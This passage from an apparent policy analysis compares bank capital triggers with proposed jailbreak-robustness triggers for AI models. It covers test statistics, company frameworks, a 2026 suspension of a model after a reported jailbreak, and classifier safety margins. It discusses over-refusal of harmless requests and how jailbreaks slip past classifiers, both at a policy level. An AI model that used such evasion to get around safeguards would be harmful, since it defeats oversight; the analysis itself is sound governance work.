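Estrella and colleagues also found that the leverage ratio predicted failure about as well as the risk-weighted ratio over one or two years, although the risk-weighted ratio did better over longer periods. They recommend simple ratios as a timely backstop that is easy to calculate. By analogy, a crude robustness test repeated often may give a more useful warning than an elaborate one that takes months. But its results would first have to be shown to predict actual harm, and there is no record of AI misuse comparable to the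 record of bank failures with which to check this.

### Prompt corrective action in the financial crisis

A capital ratio can predict bank failure and still trigger action too late. *Bank Regulation* (2011) examines how prompt corrective action worked during the financial crisis. The report, by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, counts 569 banks that fell into the undercapitalized category or lower between the start of 2006 and September 2010. Of these, 270 failed, each at a loss to the insurance fund. Another 223 were still undercapitalized or on the FDIC's list of problem banks at the end of the period, and 46 had closed or merged at little or no cost to the fund. Only 30, about 5 percent, had returned to health.

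Another 25 banks failed without triggering the rule. The median loss to the insurance fund was 29.1 percent of assets for those banks and 27.7 percent for banks that had gone through the process. After adjusting for the banks' finances, GAO estimated that the process reduced losses by 1 to 3 percent of assets, but the difference could have been due to chance.

GAO blames much of this on using capital as the trigger. Losses on loans can take a long time to reduce a bank's reported capital, and nearly half of the banks that failed had been undercapitalized for no more than two quarters. Other signs appeared earlier. Most of the failures came in 2009 and 2010, but at the end of 2007 bad loans already made up 3.2 percent of assets at the banks that later failed, compared with 1 percent at similar healthy banks. GAO combined several such measures in a statistical model, which gave the banks that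 never triggered the rule an average failure risk of about 20 percent over the following year, compared with 3 percent for healthy banks.

Regulators had also noticed many of the problems. Of 252 failed banks, 82.5 percent had been on a watch list in the two years before they failed, and the median time between entering the list and failing was 631 days. But regulators often took no enforcement action, or acted only in the last days before the bank failed or its capital triggered the rule. Better early indicators would not have helped much unless someone had been required to act on them.

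These figures probably understate what the rule achieved. FDIC officials told GAO that banks often hold more capital than they need to avoid triggering the restrictions. A bank that stayed healthy for this reason doesn't appear among the 569. Developers might likewise strengthen their safeguards to avoid a robustness trigger, and a count of how often the trigger fired wouldn't include this benefit.

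### Silicon Valley Bank

SVB's capital ratios were even less useful as a warning. The bank had about $209 billion in assets at the end of 2022. Its reported ratios kept it in the well-capitalized category until shortly before California's regulator closed it on March 10, 2023. As of late March, the FDIC estimated that the failure would cost its insurance fund $20 billion.

SVB had put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds, which lost market value when interest rates rose. Accounting rules let a bank leave these losses out of its reported capital if it intends to hold the bonds until they mature. Suppose the example bank, with assets of 100 and capital of 8, held 50 in such bonds. If their market value fell to 44, the bank would still report capital of 8. But if it had to sell the bonds, it would have capital of only 2.

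A bank has to sell assets if enough depositors want their money back. According to Fortune (2023), 93 percent of SVB's deposits were above the insurance limit, and many belonged to well-connected technology and venture capital firms that withdrew their money at nearly the same time. The loss on SVB's bonds, which might have mattered little if the bank had held them to maturity, then became urgent.

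Regulators could see warning signs before SVB failed. The banking economist Kupiec (2023) told the Senate that SVB had reported the market value of these bonds to its regulators every quarter. According to GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2023), the bank nearly tripled in size from 2019 to 2021, while 19 similar banks grew by a median of 33 percent. Supervisors had 17 unresolved concerns about SVB at the end of 2019, three of them about liquidity and risk management. They downgraded the bank in June 2022 and began work on an enforcement action that summer, but had not finished it when the bank failed. The Federal Reserve (2023) concluded that its supervisors had not fully understood how vulnerable the bank was and had done too little about the problems they did find.

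In 2011, GAO urged regulators to consider triggers other than capital, which they did, but they didn't add any. In *Bank Supervision* (2024), GAO therefore asked Congress to consider requiring such triggers, for example for interest rate risk, a concentration of assets in one area, or poor management.

### Robustness as an early warning

Robustness can give an earlier warning than capital because testers can look for weaknesses before anyone exploits them. A bank's capital falls after borrowers stop paying or investments lose value. FAR.AI found hundreds of jailbreaks of Grok 4.5 without waiting for an attack. A developer can run the same kind of test on a new version and fix a weakness before releasing it.

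The warning is less useful the faster a jailbreak could lead to harm. A developer might have weeks to stop a biological weapons project, but only hours to stop an attack on a computer network.

Measured robustness lags behind actual robustness when attackers find a weakness before testers do. As with SVB's bond losses, the reported figure stays high after the real protection has gone. But SVB's regulators could have found the losses in its quarterly reports, whereas only the attackers may know about a private jailbreak or a stolen copy of the weights. Infrequent tests add to the delay, as do tests that a model already passes perfectly.

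The equivalent of bad loans would be a warning sign that appears before a universal jailbreak. One candidate is a rise in the number of attacks that work on, say, half of the requests in a domain, below FAR.AI's 75 percent threshold. Another is the success of a new technique on a competitor's model. Timm and colleagues found that some techniques raised success rates on both Grok and Gemini across all the domains, so a developer that sees a new technique work on another model has reason to test its own immediately. A growing backlog of reported jailbreaks that haven't been fixed could be a third.

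Researchers would still have to show that these signs come before universal jailbreaks often enough to justify acting on them. They could start with repeated tests of the same models, since testers have already found hundreds of universal jailbreaks. Showing that the signs also predict serious harm would be much harder. Estrella and colleagues had data on 628 bank failures, but waiting for that many AI-assisted catastrophes would be unacceptable.

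## Setting the trigger and the restrictions that follow

To use robustness as a trigger, a regulator or developer has to decide who measures it, how often, which result sets off a restriction, what the restriction is, and what lifts it. Banking law settles all of this for capital, but the nearest equivalent for AI models is a set of policies for a hypothetical developer.

### Acting on a forecast

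The hypothetical developer in the safety case of Clymer and colleagues follows three policies:

1. Before release, it tests the model's dangerous capabilities and its safeguards. It releases the model only if the estimated risk is below the threshold.
2. After release, it keeps testing, and the red team can spend months looking for jailbreaks.
3. If a test predicts that the risk will pass the threshold, the developer has a month to strengthen the safeguards or, in an extreme case, restrict access.

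Prompt corrective action starts once a bank's capital has fallen below a threshold, whereas this developer acts on a forecast. It estimates how far the risk would rise over the next month if the safeguards suddenly stopped working, and it must keep that worst case below its risk threshold.

Clymer and colleagues call the month arbitrary. It stands for however long a developer conservatively expects to need to respond, which they suggest estimating by rehearsing the response before release. In their example, the developer also buys jailbreaks on black markets whenever they become cheap enough for a novice to afford, so a falling price triggers action even if the red team has found nothing.

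### Who tests, and how often

The developer's response time limits how far apart the tests can be:

time between tests + time to respond ≤ time until the risk passes the threshold

If a developer must finish responding within three months of a jailbreak's appearance, as in the simulation by Clymer and colleagues, and the response takes one month, tests can be at most two months apart. A developer that tested every quarter might not notice a jailbreak until three months after it appeared, and would then finish responding a month too late. Clymer and colleagues therefore recommend continuous testing, perhaps through a bounty program. Quarterly tests could still be useful if some events, such as the publication of a universal jailbreak, triggered an immediate response. Bank rules similarly combine regular reports with a 15-day deadline for reporting events that may have lowered a bank's category.

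Banks calculate their own capital ratios, but they follow accounting rules set by others, and examiners check the results. Similarly, an AI developer could run its own jailbreak tests while an outside body chose the attacks and repeated some of the tests.

The rule would also have to avoid penalizing developers for searching thoroughly for jailbreaks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that one part of the company's automated search used an estimated 200,000 GPU-hours. OpenAI's searches found new jailbreaks that got the model to help write software exploits, and the company then added protections against them. If every jailbreak counted toward the trigger, a developer that searched this thoroughly would face restrictions sooner than one that barely searched. It would be better to count only a fixed number of attacks chosen by the outside body. Jailbreaks the developer found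 itself could count if it failed to fix them by a deadline.

The outside body would have to keep its attacks secret so that developers couldn't train on them. OpenAI already does something similar internally. Half of the prompts in its fixed jailbreak tests for Astra came from an attacker program that OpenAI had not used to generate training data.

The rule also has to define a successful attack. OpenAI's outside testers first check whether a jailbreak gets the model to do things the company's policies forbid. For cyber jailbreaks, they then measure how much capability the model loses under the jailbreak, using ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Four private organizations found no jailbreak of Astra that met the criteria.

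### Error rates of a count

Suppose an outside body tries 20 new attacks on a model every quarter, and three or more successes set off a restriction. If each attack independently has a chance p of getting past the safeguards, the chance of a restriction is:

P(3 or more) = 1 − (1 − p)^20 − 20p(1 − p)^19 − 190p²(1 − p)^18

Suppose also that the regulator considers a 5 percent failure rate acceptable and a 20 percent rate dangerous. The table compares this rule with a stricter cutoff and a larger test.

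| True failure rate of the safeguards | 3 or more of 20 attacks | 4 or more of 20 attacks | 10 or more of 100 attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8% | 2% | 3% |
| 10% | 32% | 13% | 55% |
| 20% | 79% | 59% | over 99% |

With 20 attacks and a trigger of three successes, the rule would miss dangerous safeguards in about one in five quarterly tests. It would also restrict a model with acceptable safeguards in 8 percent of quarters, or at least once in 27 percent of years. If the regulator tested five domains separately, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year would rise to 79 percent. Raising the trigger to four successes would reduce false alarms but miss more dangerous safeguards. Only a larger test would reduce both errors, and someone would have to invent and pay for the additional attacks.

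These figures are optimistic because attacks are rarely independent. If the 20 attacks were really four ideas with five variants each, and all the variants of an idea worked or failed together, the false alarm rate would rise from 8 to 19 percent and the chance of catching the dangerous safeguards would fall from 79 to 59 percent. Grading errors also make the test less accurate. With the error rates that Timm and colleagues found in their automated graders, the false alarm rate would rise from the original 8 percent to about 12 percent, and the chance of catching the dangerous safeguards would fall from the original 79 percent to about 69 percent.

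### The Basel zones

Bank regulators faced the same problem in 1996, when the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, let banks use their own models to calculate how much capital to hold against trading losses. A bank's model has to predict a daily loss that the bank should exceed on only one day in 100. Regulators count how many of 250 trading days had a larger loss, and an accurate model should average 2.5 such exceptions.

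| Zone | Exceptions in 250 days | Consequence | Chance for an accurate model (1% of days) | Chance for a model that fails on 2% of days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 0–4 | None: the capital multiplier stays at its minimum of 3 | 89% | 44% |
| Yellow | 5–9 | The multiplier normally rises to between 3.4 and 3.85 | 11% | 53% |
| Red | 10 or more | The multiplier rises to 4, and regulators presume that the model is faulty | under 0.1% | 3% |

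Regulators set the bank's capital by applying the multiplier to its own risk estimate, so a bank with a doubtful model has to hold more capital. In the yellow zone, either a good model or a bad one could have produced the exceptions, and the bank can try to explain them. An accurate model almost never reaches the red zone, so the penalty grows with the strength of the evidence against the model.

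A count of jailbreaks could work the same way. With 20 attacks, zero to two successes would be green, three to five yellow, and six or more red. A yellow result would lead only to closer monitoring and a second test with 20 new attacks. Wider blocking would follow if at least three of the new attacks succeeded, or if any test was red. A model with acceptable safeguards would then face wider blocking in 0.6 percent of quarters instead of 8 percent. The chance of catching safeguards that fail 20 percent of the time would drop only from 79 to 67 percent.

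The disadvantage is the delay during the second test. Banks get a new observation every trading day at no extra cost, and traders don't adjust the market to defeat banks' models. Jailbreak testers, by contrast, have to keep replacing attacks that developers have learned to block.

### An illustrative ladder

The following ladder shows how the parts could fit together. Its thresholds are invented, and no regulator or company has adopted it. Each step except the last applies to one domain, such as biology.

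| Step | What sets it off | Restriction | What lifts it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. More monitoring | 3 to 5 of 20 attacks succeed | Closer monitoring, and a new test within two weeks | No more than 2 of 20 new attacks succeed |
| 2. Wider blocking | 3 or more succeed in the new test, or 6 or more in any test | The model refuses borderline requests, including many harmless ones | A repair, then two tests in a row with no more than 2 successes |
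| 3. Verified users only | Experts find a universal jailbreak in less time than the unguarded model would save an attacker (a buffer ratio below 1) | Only vetted customers can use the model in the domain | A ratio above 1 after the experts have tried to adapt the old attack |
| 4. Withdrawal of the capability | The developer fails to repair a public universal jailbreak by the deadline | A weaker model answers all requests in the domain | The same, confirmed by outside testers |
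| 5. Suspension | The jailbreak also gets around step 4, or works in several dangerous domains | Nobody can use the model | Outside testers confirm the repair in every affected domain |

Wider blocking and the withdrawal of a capability both depend on classifiers, which the jailbreak may have just defeated. A broad classifier only has to recognize that a request is about biology, which is easier than judging whether it is harmful, but an attacker may be able to disguise the subject too. Limiting access to verified users, or suspending the model, works even if the classifiers are useless. A regulator should therefore be able to skip straight to these steps. Bank law already allows this, since a sudden loss can put a bank directly into a lower category.

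The conditions for lifting a restriction have to be stricter than those for avoiding it. If a repair did nothing and the safeguards still failed 20 percent of the time, the model would have a 21 percent chance of passing one test of 20 attacks, but only a 4 percent chance of passing two in a row. If the repair cut the failure rate to 5 percent, the model would have an 85 percent chance of passing both tests.

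OpenAI already takes some of these steps with individual accounts. It may monitor a suspicious account more closely, block more of its requests, ask the user to apply for a vetted-access program, remove the account's access to advanced biology or cyber capabilities, or ban it. It also trained Astra with a stricter refusal setting for higher-risk accounts, which disallows most of the borderline cyber work the model would normally do. A developer with a setting like this could probably apply it to all users at short notice, without retraining the model. A robustness trigger would differ from OpenAI's approach by responding to the condition of the safeguards rather than to what a particular user does.

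### The access limits on GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI also restricted access for a whole category of work when it released Astra in September 2026. The model was widely available, but only a small group of testers could use its most advanced cyber capabilities. According to Fortune (2026), the group includes the US government and organizations that protect critical infrastructure, though OpenAI declined to name them. OpenAI planned to expand access later through Daybreak Blue, a program for people who defend computer systems.

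In the system card's tests, the limits sharply reduced the share of cyber tasks that Astra completed. With standard access, it completed 2.4 percent of tasks that involved writing a proof-of-concept exploit, a small program that shows whether a flaw is really dangerous. With Daybreak Blue, it completed 92 percent. For cyber red-teaming tasks, the figure rose from 7.4 to 76.9 percent. Safeguards still apply with Daybreak Blue, and Astra fully completed only 3.5 percent of the requests in a separate test of arbitrary cyber work.

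In August, OpenAI imposed stricter internal controls on Astra because it could not rule out that the model had reached the highest level of cyber capability in the company's safety framework. In OpenAI's own tests, Astra resisted jailbreaks much better than its predecessor. In terms of the buffer ratio, OpenAI was reacting to an increase in the hours the model could save an attacker. A trigger based only on robustness would have allowed wider access to Astra.

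OpenAI has not published a numerical threshold for lifting the limits. It told Fortune that it would widen access once it was confident that Astra had "the right calibration". OpenAI may have good reasons to keep some flexibility with a new kind of model, but outsiders cannot tell how close the company is to meeting this condition.

### Company frameworks

Twelve AI companies had published safety policies by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Nine set capability thresholds, and nine gave conditions for halting a release. Almost all the thresholds describe what a model can do rather than how well its safeguards must work. For example, version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework defines "critical capability levels" at which a model without mitigations could pose a heightened risk of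 severe harm.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* forbids releasing very capable models until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) promised stronger requirements for meeting that standard in practice, but a critique, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, found it "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice". In August 2026, OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework again, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

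A companion document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, leaves the decision on whether a model has crossed a threshold to "a holistic judgment". If the remaining risk is too high, OpenAI will not release the model without further safeguards. It also promises to record the foreseeable conditions under which its reasons for accepting a risk would no longer hold. One of those conditions could be a measured level of robustness, which would come close to a trigger. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) adds that a model must pass a safety review before moving from research to internal use and then to public release. These reviews control whether a model advances, but a robustness trigger would also have to cover models already in use.

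In 2025, Anthropic required safeguards that were "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" a dangerous capability, but it did not set a numerical threshold for this. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, relies on a safety roadmap, risk reports and outside review of those reports. Since April 2026, the trust that helps govern the company has been able to request such a review and approve the reviewers, according to the policy's change log. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, calls flexibility the fundamental design principle of version 3.0, the first in the current series. This approach can take account of evidence that a fixed count would miss, but it makes it harder for outsiders to hold the company accountable.

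xAI, now SpaceXAI, did set a number. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) made it a condition of deployment that a model answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. The limit no longer stands. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), in effect since June 30, contains no such figure. It says that the company may test a model again after an update, a serious incident or a material change in the reasons for accepting its risks. The company may also limit some functions to trusted users, or temporarily shut a system down if running it would unjustifiably increase a risk. The framework leaves these restrictions to the company's judgment and does not tie them to a test score.

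The old limit had serious weaknesses. In *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, the critic ailabwatch pointed out that xAI had not specified whether the limit applied with or without jailbreaks. A model could refuse every plain request and still fail against the simplest attack. Even if the limit applied under attack, an attacker with 20 independent tries could get an answer 64 percent of the time. The critic also found that xAI had not reported whether its coding model Grok Code Fast 1 met the limit. The framework set no consequence for a model that exceeded the limit after release.

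A numerical limit also means little without a named test. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit that helped xAI build its set of questions, later tested Astra with a different set. Astra refused 82.9 percent of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse. The remaining 17 percent or so is more than three times xAI's old limit. This doesn't show that Astra was less safe than xAI's models, because the questions were different, and SecureBio has noted that the answers a model gives when it doesn't refuse can vary a lot in how dangerous they are.

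### Law

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI asks signatories to define measurable risk tiers for their models. According to a passage quoted by METR, they must define the tiers in terms of capabilities and may add other suitable metrics. A company could therefore include robustness to jailbreaks, but the code does not require this or specify a minimum level. If a company judges a risk unacceptable, it must respond with measures such as stronger safeguards, restricted access or withdrawal of the model.

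California's Senate Bill 53 takes a similar approach. Large developers must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they set thresholds for catastrophic capabilities. They must also report critical safety incidents, but discovering a jailbreak that has caused no harm would generally not count. New York's RAISE Act, which largely follows the California model, will require developers to report serious incidents within 72 hours. It places a new AI office in the Department of Financial Services, which also supervises the state's banks, but the Act sets no equivalent of the minimum capital ratio that banks must meet.

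| Framework or law | Number for safeguard performance | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | None | No release if the remaining risk is unacceptable, in the company's judgment |
| Anthropic, 2025 standard | None | Safeguards must meet a standard described in words |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 | None: thresholds describe capabilities | Mitigations once a model reaches a capability level |
| xAI, December 2025 | Fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions answered | Condition of deployment, with no fixed response to a later failure |
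| xAI, June 2026 | None | Limited access or a temporary shutdown, at the company's discretion |
| EU Code of Practice | None: companies define their own tiers | Measures that bring the risk back to an acceptable level |
| California | None | Developers must comply with their own published frameworks |
| New York | None | Reports of serious incidents, with fines for violations |

California's law could make a voluntary trigger binding, because a developer that wrote a number and a consequence into its framework would have to comply with them. But this also gives companies a reason to leave numbers out. There is no evidence that xAI dropped its limit for this reason, and its December 2025 framework, which xAI wrote to comply with the law, still contained the number.

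### Blocked requests and computing costs

Stricter safeguards also block legitimate work. In SecureBio's tests, Astra refused more of the dangerous requests than GPT-5.6 Sol did, but it allowed only 95.3 percent of the harmless ones, compared with 99 percent for Sol. At those rates, Sol would fail to answer 10,000 of a million harmless biology requests, and Astra would fail to answer 47,000. OpenAI's own tests found a smaller increase in the share of harmless biology requests refused, from 1.1 to 2.2 percent.

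People who defend computer systems have a similar problem. The leading models have often been refusing their requests, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). OpenAI warned that Astra's checks might also interrupt long-running tasks or tasks that don't appear to involve cybersecurity. Extending a restriction to more users after a bad test result would delay some security repairs, which could help attackers.

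Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how a company can start with a wide safety margin and narrow it later. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, including many that were almost certainly harmless. When the classifier flags a question, a less capable model, currently Claude Opus 5, answers instead. Anthropic says waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the release of the whole model by weeks or months.

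Anthropic then rewrote the classifier's rules with advice from experts, retrained it and checked that it still generally caught harmful and borderline requests. In August 2026, it reported that the new version reduced these switches to a weaker model by about 85 percent in its tests. Users can now get more help with lab results, symptoms and biology lessons, but Fable 5 still doesn't answer requests about virology, toxicology or molecular design. The announcement doesn't include a figure comparing how easily the old and new classifiers can be jailbroken, which a regulator would want before letting a developer block less.

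Monitoring takes computing power as well. OpenAI limits how much its misuse monitoring uses by checking every conversation with a fast classifier and passing only the suspicious ones to a slower model that reasons about them. As an invented example, suppose the fast check adds 1 percent to the computing power a conversation uses and the slow one adds 50 percent. If the fast check flags 2 percent of conversations, monitoring adds 2 percent to the total. If a bad test result led the developer to make the fast check more sensitive, so that it flagged 10 percent, monitoring would add 6 percent. This is a modest increase for the first in a series of escalating responses. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that another kind of monitoring, which looks for unauthorized actions by Astra itself, has a "significant compute cost".

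### Buffers that firms are afraid to use

A buffer is useful only if a firm can draw on it. The Basel III international bank rules set a minimum for common equity of 4.5 percent of risk-weighted assets and add a conservation buffer of another 2.5 percent. A bank may use the buffer to absorb losses and keep lending, but it then faces limits on dividends, share buybacks and bonuses. If its capital falls into the lowest quarter of the buffer, it may not pay out any of its earnings.

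When the Covid-19 pandemic began in 2020, regulators in the United States and Europe encouraged banks to use their capital buffers, but few did. The Basel Committee's later reviews found some evidence that banks with little capital above their buffers lent less than banks with more. Banks had reason to fear the limits on dividends and investors' reactions, and they couldn't be sure how soon they would have to rebuild the buffer. The evidence is not conclusive, because government support kept many borrowers from defaulting and few banks needed to use their buffers. But if banks cut lending to avoid using a buffer, the buffer works more like a higher minimum capital requirement.

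A robustness trigger could have the same effect. Suppose restrictions begin at a buffer ratio of 1.5 and the model is suspended at 1. A developer that fears any public restriction might aim for 2, and blocking more harmless requests may be the quickest way to get there. Under such a rule, Anthropic would have had less reason to narrow its biology classifier, because continuing to block almost all biology questions would have been safer for the company, though worse for users.

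One way to reduce this problem is to test harmless requests at the same time and cap the share that a model may refuse. Another is to make the first step mild, so that a developer loses little by reaching it. The regulator could also keep a yellow result confidential until the second test. This would spare a developer the bad publicity of a false alarm, but customers would keep relying on safeguards that might already have failed.

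## The suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

In June 2026, with no such ladder in force, the US government restricted Claude Fable 5 about a day after Amazon told officials about a jailbreak. The order is the closest thing so far to a real robustness trigger, although officials may have had other reasons to act.

### From release to return

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the two share one underlying model, which can find and exploit software vulnerabilities better than all but the most skilled people. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, a program in which companies try to find flaws in their own software before attackers do.

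Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, tested Fable 5 that week and got it to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. Amazon told Anthropic about the findings, and on Thursday, June 11, its chief executive, Andy Jassy, also told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Jassy raised the findings on a call with the White House about something else, and that officials referred him to Bessent. *The whirlwind 24 hours that led to export controls on Anthropic* (Cai and Haslett, 2026) cites a person who said Amazon was responding to the administration's request for feedback. At least five other companies called officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

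On Friday, June 12, senior officials held three calls with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and urged him to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down and cited a "national security threat" without giving details. Amodei argued that officials had misunderstood the finding. At 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received an export-control directive from the Commerce Department.

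The directive was an "is-informed" letter, which imposes a license requirement on one named company. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls this use of export controls unprecedented. Anthropic now needed a license to give any foreign national access to either model, including those in the United States and those who worked for Anthropic. It had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone that evening.

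Talks in Washington the following week ended without agreement. On June 26, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for a set of US organizations. The Commerce Department lifted all the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned on July 1, after 18 full days offline.

### Two accounts of one jailbreak

Anthropic described the jailbreak as narrow from the start. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published on June 12, the evening of the order, the company said it had seen the technique used to find a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. It later tested other models and reported that many weaker ones, including its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the openly available Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. In one case, Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. The statement had not mentioned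 this code. Every model Anthropic tested could produce the same demonstration, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5.

These comparisons come from Anthropic. Anthropic also reports that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), who tested the safeguards from before and after the repair, agree that both are "extraordinarily strong". There is some outside support. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read the Amazon report, which she had received from Anthropic, and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with it. She thought the researchers had found the flaws by asking the kind of questions that defenders normally ask an AI model. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* also judges the jailbreak minor at most, but admits to knowing very little about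 the details.

The administration explained itself mostly through unnamed officials, who told reporters that Amazon's researchers had reached parts of the Mythos model that posed a national security threat. A White House official told Cai and Haslett that the administration had consulted the National Security Agency (NSA) about the findings and felt it had "proof". After talks ended on June 15, officials still believed that users could get around some of the guardrails to reach the model's stronger cyber capabilities, according to a Wired report quoted in Political Wire's *Anthropic Is Still at Odds with the White House* (2026). None of these accounts includes a test result that an outsider could check. Amazon says it does not share the details of its discussions with governments. Jassy had also told Bessent that he was concerned about the cyber capabilities of all the leading models, including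 those of other companies.

Both sides could be right about what Amazon found. If weaker models can find the same flaws, the examples in the report gave attackers nothing new. But they show only what Amazon's researchers did with the technique, and the technique might have exposed more on harder targets. Testing it on vulnerabilities that only a Mythos-class model can discover would show whether it can. Anthropic says the technique exposed no capability unique to Mythos, but the comparisons it describes cover only the flaws in the report.

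The two sides also disagree about how Anthropic behaved. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said Amodei had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken*. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have come if Anthropic had taken the report seriously. A source close to Anthropic said that the company had notified the government several times before the release and that officials had not objected.

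The jailbreak may not have been the only reason for the order. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reports a suspicion that a Chinese group had gained access to Mythos. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. By that account, Anthropic had damaged officials' trust by adding about 50 organizations to a list of Mythos users that the government had already approved. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. The administration was also in a dispute with Anthropic over military use of its models. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the same jailbreak would have led to the same order against another developer.

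### The safety margin

Anthropic's defense depends on how it sets its classifiers. In computer security, harmful and harmless requests can look almost the same, so the company also blocks many that are probably harmless. It calls these blocked but low-risk requests the safety margin.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a classifier scores each request from 0 to 100 for risk, and that harmful requests score 70 or more. A jailbreak disguises requests so that each scores 15 points lower. If the classifier blocks everything scoring 60 or more, a harmful request that should score 72 now scores 57 and gets through. If it blocks everything scoring 40 or more, that request is still blocked. The jailbreak then lets through only requests that should have scored between 40 and 55, none of which are harmful. To get a harmful request through, a jailbreak would have to lower scores by more than 30 points.

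The safety margin is more like bank capital than most safeguards are, because the developer can choose its size and it has a continuous drawback, though that drawback is blocked requests instead of a financial cost. Anthropic made the margin for Fable 5 much larger than for any earlier model. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* judged Fable 5's filters almost certainly stricter than those of any other leading model. But a wide margin gives little protection against a jailbreak that completely hides the nature of a request from the classifiers.

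Anthropic places every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by June 30 inside the margin. This fits the categories Anthropic published in July for most of Amazon's findings. Finding vulnerabilities that other tools can already find counts as "low-risk dual use", much of which Fable 5 blocks only as a precaution. The exploit code fits less well, because Anthropic lists developing exploits as "high-risk dual use", which it intends Fable 5 to block until it can limit such work to trusted users. Anthropic could reply that code Haiku 4.5 can also write is not dangerous. That may be correct, but the severity of a jailbreak would then depend on which other models the developer compares its model with.

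A robustness trigger would have to define in advance what counts as a successful jailbreak. Amazon's technique would succeed if testers counted every answer that the classifiers were set to block, but by Anthropic's account it would fail if they counted only harmful answers. Under the broader definition, a developer that widened its margin by blocking more harmless requests could also appear less robust, because a jailbreak could get more of those requests answered.

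### The repair and the terms of return

Anthropic trained a new classifier to recognize the behavior described in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases, and that the information that still gets through is not detailed enough to help an attacker. When the classifier blocks a request, Opus 4.8 answers instead. The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, though Anthropic gave no figure for the increase.

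The 99 percent figure applies to one known technique, and Anthropic did not report how well the classifier blocks adapted versions of it. If exactly 1 percent of attempts got through, an attacker would have a 63 percent chance of getting at least one answer in 100 independent tries. This matters only if the answers are useful, which Anthropic says they aren't. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 in July, but it was testing the repaired model, so its result can't show how robust the model was on June 12.

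It is also unclear whether the repair ended the suspension. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that his department had withdrawn the controls after evaluating the "diversion risks now presented" by the models, meaning the risk that the models would reach people who should not have them. According to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, it was not immediately clear which changes or assurances had persuaded officials.

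Anthropic made several commitments to the government when the models returned:

- It will give designated officials early access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, so that they can test both before a broad release.
- It will quickly investigate significant jailbreaks, notify the government, and share the new safeguards for independent testing.
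- It will provide staff and computing power for joint research.
- It will work with the government and other companies toward a voluntary security standard for the industry.

Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman of Reuters saw Lutnick's letter lifting the controls. In it, he wrote that Anthropic had also agreed to report malicious activity and to work on protocols for future models. The department reserved the right to consider a new license requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. The early access could help officials find a weakness before the public gets the model. But officials had not objected before the June release, and none of these commitments specifies a test result that would stop a release.

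### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

While the models were still offline, Anthropic and the White House began working on benchmarks for judging later jailbreaks. According to *White House Works With Anthropic on AI Model Security Rules* (2026), these were to cover how far a jailbreak bypassed the safeguards, which capabilities it exposed and what the practical consequences were. In July, Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it had worked on with its Glasswing partners. It scores a jailbreak on four axes:

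| Axis | Question | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does the jailbreak take an attacker beyond the tools already available? | Existing tools can do the same | It produces expert-level work or greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences |
| Breadth | How many different targets and types of attack does it work on? | A single vulnerability | Many distinct tasks |
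| Ease of weaponization | How much effort and skill with AI models does an attack take, once the attacker knows the technique? | Skilled prompting and many retries | One or two attempts |
| Discoverability | How easily can an attacker obtain the technique? | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | It is already public |

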